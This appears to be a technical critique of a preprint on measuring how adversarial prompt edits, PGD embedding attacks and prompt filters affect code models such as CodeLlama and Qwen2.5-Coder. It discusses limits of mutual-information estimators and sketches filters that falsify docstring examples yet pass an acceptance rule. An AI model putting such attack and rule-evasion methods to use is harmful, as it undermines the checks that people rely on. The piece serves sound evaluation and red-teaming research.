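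McAllester and Stratos turn this into a general limit. Suppose one in $N$ of the shuffled pairs were really matched. The true value could then be no more than $\ln N$, but a sample of $N$ shuffled pairs would miss all the matched ones at least a quarter of the time. A lower bound that is valid for every distribution must allow for this, so a bound computed from $N$ samples can rarely exceed $\ln N$. This argument assumes that the matched distribution is fully known. For the more realistic case where the tester has only samples of pairs, McAllester and Stratos prove a looser limit of $2\ln N + 5$ nats, which applies to methods with 99% confidence and at least 50 samples. For 164 tasks, this limit is 15.2 nats, still below the 16.85 in the pool test.

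A large estimate can still be correct under the theorem, but it needs assumptions about the data to back it up. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator without guarantees, which estimates two entropies and subtracts one from the other, and find that it can give sensible results for large values.

Tai checked MINE on artificial data with known mutual information, using 1,200 three-dimensional samples. MINE was off by at most 0.23 nats when the true value was between 0.43 and 1.53, and it estimated 0.36 when the true value was 0.06. That is reassuring for small values and large samples, but the code experiments have 164 samples or fewer, eight dimensions and some estimates above 30 nats. On the code data, MINE also estimated between 2.3 and 4.1 nats for shuffled pairs, which should have no mutual information. The Cap of 1.76 in the pool test is lower than all of its estimates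 for shuffled pairs, so it may be only noise.

#### The author's reply

Tai anticipates the comparison with $\ln 164$ and writes that the reported values are proxies tied to one embedding and one estimator. They are not entropies over the 164 tasks, so $\ln 164$ does not limit them. Tai uses them to rank cases and to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, and both estimators separate the two.

That is a reasonable use of a proxy, but the inequality depends on absolute amounts. It compares the sum of two quantities with the sum of two others, which is meaningful only if all four are correct on the same scale. The problem is worse if the embeddings are treated as truly continuous. An exact copy of a continuous variable has infinite mutual information with the original, so any finite estimate would be infinitely too small for an edit that changes no programs.

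### The PGD test

PGD changed the programs more than any other attack. None of the 20 function bodies matched its original, and on average about three quarters of the text had changed. Tai describes the result as a collapse of the model's output, and the attack as a stress test, not a simulation of how people might reword a prompt.

A perturbation of 0.5 per entry is very large compared with the embeddings themselves. By the first section's rough estimate, the entries of a token embedding have a standard deviation of 0.02, so each could move by 25 standard deviations. Moving every entry by 0.5 would produce a shift of length $0.5\sqrt{4096} = 32$, compared with 1.28 for the token's own vector. Measurements from other models support this. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) reports that most of the 32,000 token embeddings in a Llama 2 chat model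 lie close to their average, and CodeLlama derives from the Llama family. For BERT-tiny, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a median nearest-neighbour distance of 0.106 in the same ℓ∞ norm, about a fifth of Tai's limit. If CodeLlama's embeddings are similar, the allowed set contains practically every other prompt of the same length, including prompts for different tasks.

At that size, random noise might do as much damage as PGD. Tai reports no run with random perturbations, so it isn't clear whether the gradient contributed anything. The preprint also doesn't state the attack's loss or step size. The loss matters because one designed to break programs would lower Sec, while an attack on the inequality has to raise the left side relative to the right. If each step is smaller than 0.017, 30 steps from a zero shift can't reach the limit.

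The right side for PGD includes the 12.58 nats that Tai measured for renamed variables in the edit pool. Nobody measured how much information the PGD prompts shared with the originals. The prompt term did not affect the result of this test, because $H(z^*)$ alone was 21.10 and the left side was only 7.68.

With 20 tasks, the largest possible mutual information is $\ln 20 = 3.0$ nats, and both Cap and Sec are above that. The tasks were also unusually easy. CodeLlama solved 15 of them without an attack but only 36% of the full benchmark, and fewer than one in 2,000 random samples of 20 would include that many solved tasks. They may have been the first 20 in the benchmark. The fall to three solved tasks is too large to be chance, but the 75% and 15% solve rates are weak evidence about the other 144 tasks.

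### Filters with false examples

Tai came closer to a real adversarial test elsewhere in the preprint, with an attack on the rule for accepting a prompt filter. The rule has four conditions:

1. Pass@1 falls by no more than five points.
2. A simple parser can still recover the type and sign of the outputs in the prompt's examples, with an error rate of at most 10%.
3. The estimate of the information shared by the filtered original and edited prompts falls by at least 25%.
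4. Sec does not rise.

The second condition comes from another of Tai's theorems. Let $A$ and $B$ be the filtered versions of the original and edited prompts, and let $Y$ be the types and signs of the example outputs. Then

$$I(A;B) \ge H(Y) - H(Y \mid A) - H(Y \mid B).$$

For HumanEval, $Y$ has 34 possible values and an entropy of 2.19 nats. If the parser makes errors on 10% of prompts, Fano's inequality limits each of the last two terms to 0.675 nats, so $A$ and $B$ must share at least 0.84 nats. A filter that keeps the examples readable therefore can't remove all the shared information. These 0.84 nats describe the task, which users want a filter to preserve, so keeping them is hardly a security failure.

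The third condition can penalise a good filter for the same reason. If an attacker adds a comment and the filter deletes all comments, the two filtered prompts become identical and share as much information as possible. In Tai's CodeLlama results, deleting comments raised the average pass rate on edited prompts from 33% to 35% and left pass@1 at 36%. That increase may be due to chance, but the estimate of shared information rose by 48%, so the filter failed the condition. Tai recognises that the measure mixes the task's meaning with traces of the edit, and adds a separate test in which a classifier predicts the type of edit. Deleting comments reduced the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 39%, while random guessing would give 25%.

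Tai attacked the rule with two filters that falsify the examples in docstrings. If a docstring listed 2 as the result of `count_even([1, 2, 4])`, both filters would keep the call but replace the 2, one with a wrong value of the same type and the other with a placeholder. The hidden unit tests don't change, so a model that ignores the examples can still pass them.

Tai tried both filters on four models. On Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, each filter lowered pass@1 by only 1.8 points, the estimate of shared information by about 27%, and Sec slightly. Both met every condition except the second. According to the caption, three of the eight combinations did so, but the table shows only these two. The next closest lowered the estimate of shared information by 17%. Without the second condition, two filters that give the model false examples would have passed.

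This test was designed to find a clear failure, and two filters showed that three of the conditions were not enough. It is less convincing as a test of the fourth condition. Tai says that the filters produce a parser error of at least 50% "by construction" but gives no measured value. But the parser records only type and sign, so it would miss a change from 2 to 3 in the example for `count_even`.

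### Designing tests that could fail

Since the inequality can't fail, the first thing to test is the estimator. A tester can build pairs with a known amount of information from the programs that the model has already written. For each sample, draw one of the 164 tasks at random and take its program. With probability $1-e$, pair the program with itself, and otherwise pair it with the program for a different random task. If all the programs have different embeddings, the true mutual information is

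$$\ln 164 - h(e) - e \ln 163,$$

where $h(e) = -e\ln e - (1-e)\ln(1-e)$. This gives 5.10 nats for $e = 0$, 1.86 for $e = 0.5$ and 0.19 for $e = 0.9$. The tester could decide in advance to reject any estimator that misses one of these values by more than 0.5 nats when it has only 164 samples. Judging by the synonym edits, MINE would fail at $e = 0$. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) offers another source of data for such checks.

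To test the model, we need claims about whether its programs work. CodeLlama solves 59 of the 164 tasks without an attack. Each of Tai's three attacks suits a different claim about tasks like these.

| Claim | Test | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 23 edits breaks any of the 59 programs | Run all 1,357 edited prompts | One failure, if the edit left the task unchanged |
| No comment of up to ten tokens breaks more than 10% of such tasks | Optimise a comment on 30 tasks and try it on the other 29 | Seven or more failures among the 29 |
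| No shift of up to 0.075 per token breaks any of the 59 programs | PGD with an ℓ2 limit on each row, a stated loss and several restarts | One failure that recurs when the tester repeats the run |

The second row uses seven because a comment that breaks exactly 10% of tasks would break seven or more of 29 only about 2% of the time. In the third row, 0.075 is about 5% of the estimated distance to the nearest token. The tester should replace it with a value from CodeLlama's own embedding table. Tai's limit of 0.5 per entry is still useful as the upper end of the range, because an attack that doesn't break nearly everything at that limit must have a bug.

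The acceptance rule needs to be tested with a filter designed to meet its second condition. The filter would replace each example output with a wrong value of the same type and sign, so that the parser's error rate stays at its usual 3%. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B is the obvious model to start with, because the earlier filters already met the other three conditions on it. If the new filter also meets those three, the rule will have accepted a filter that gives the model false information about what the program should return.
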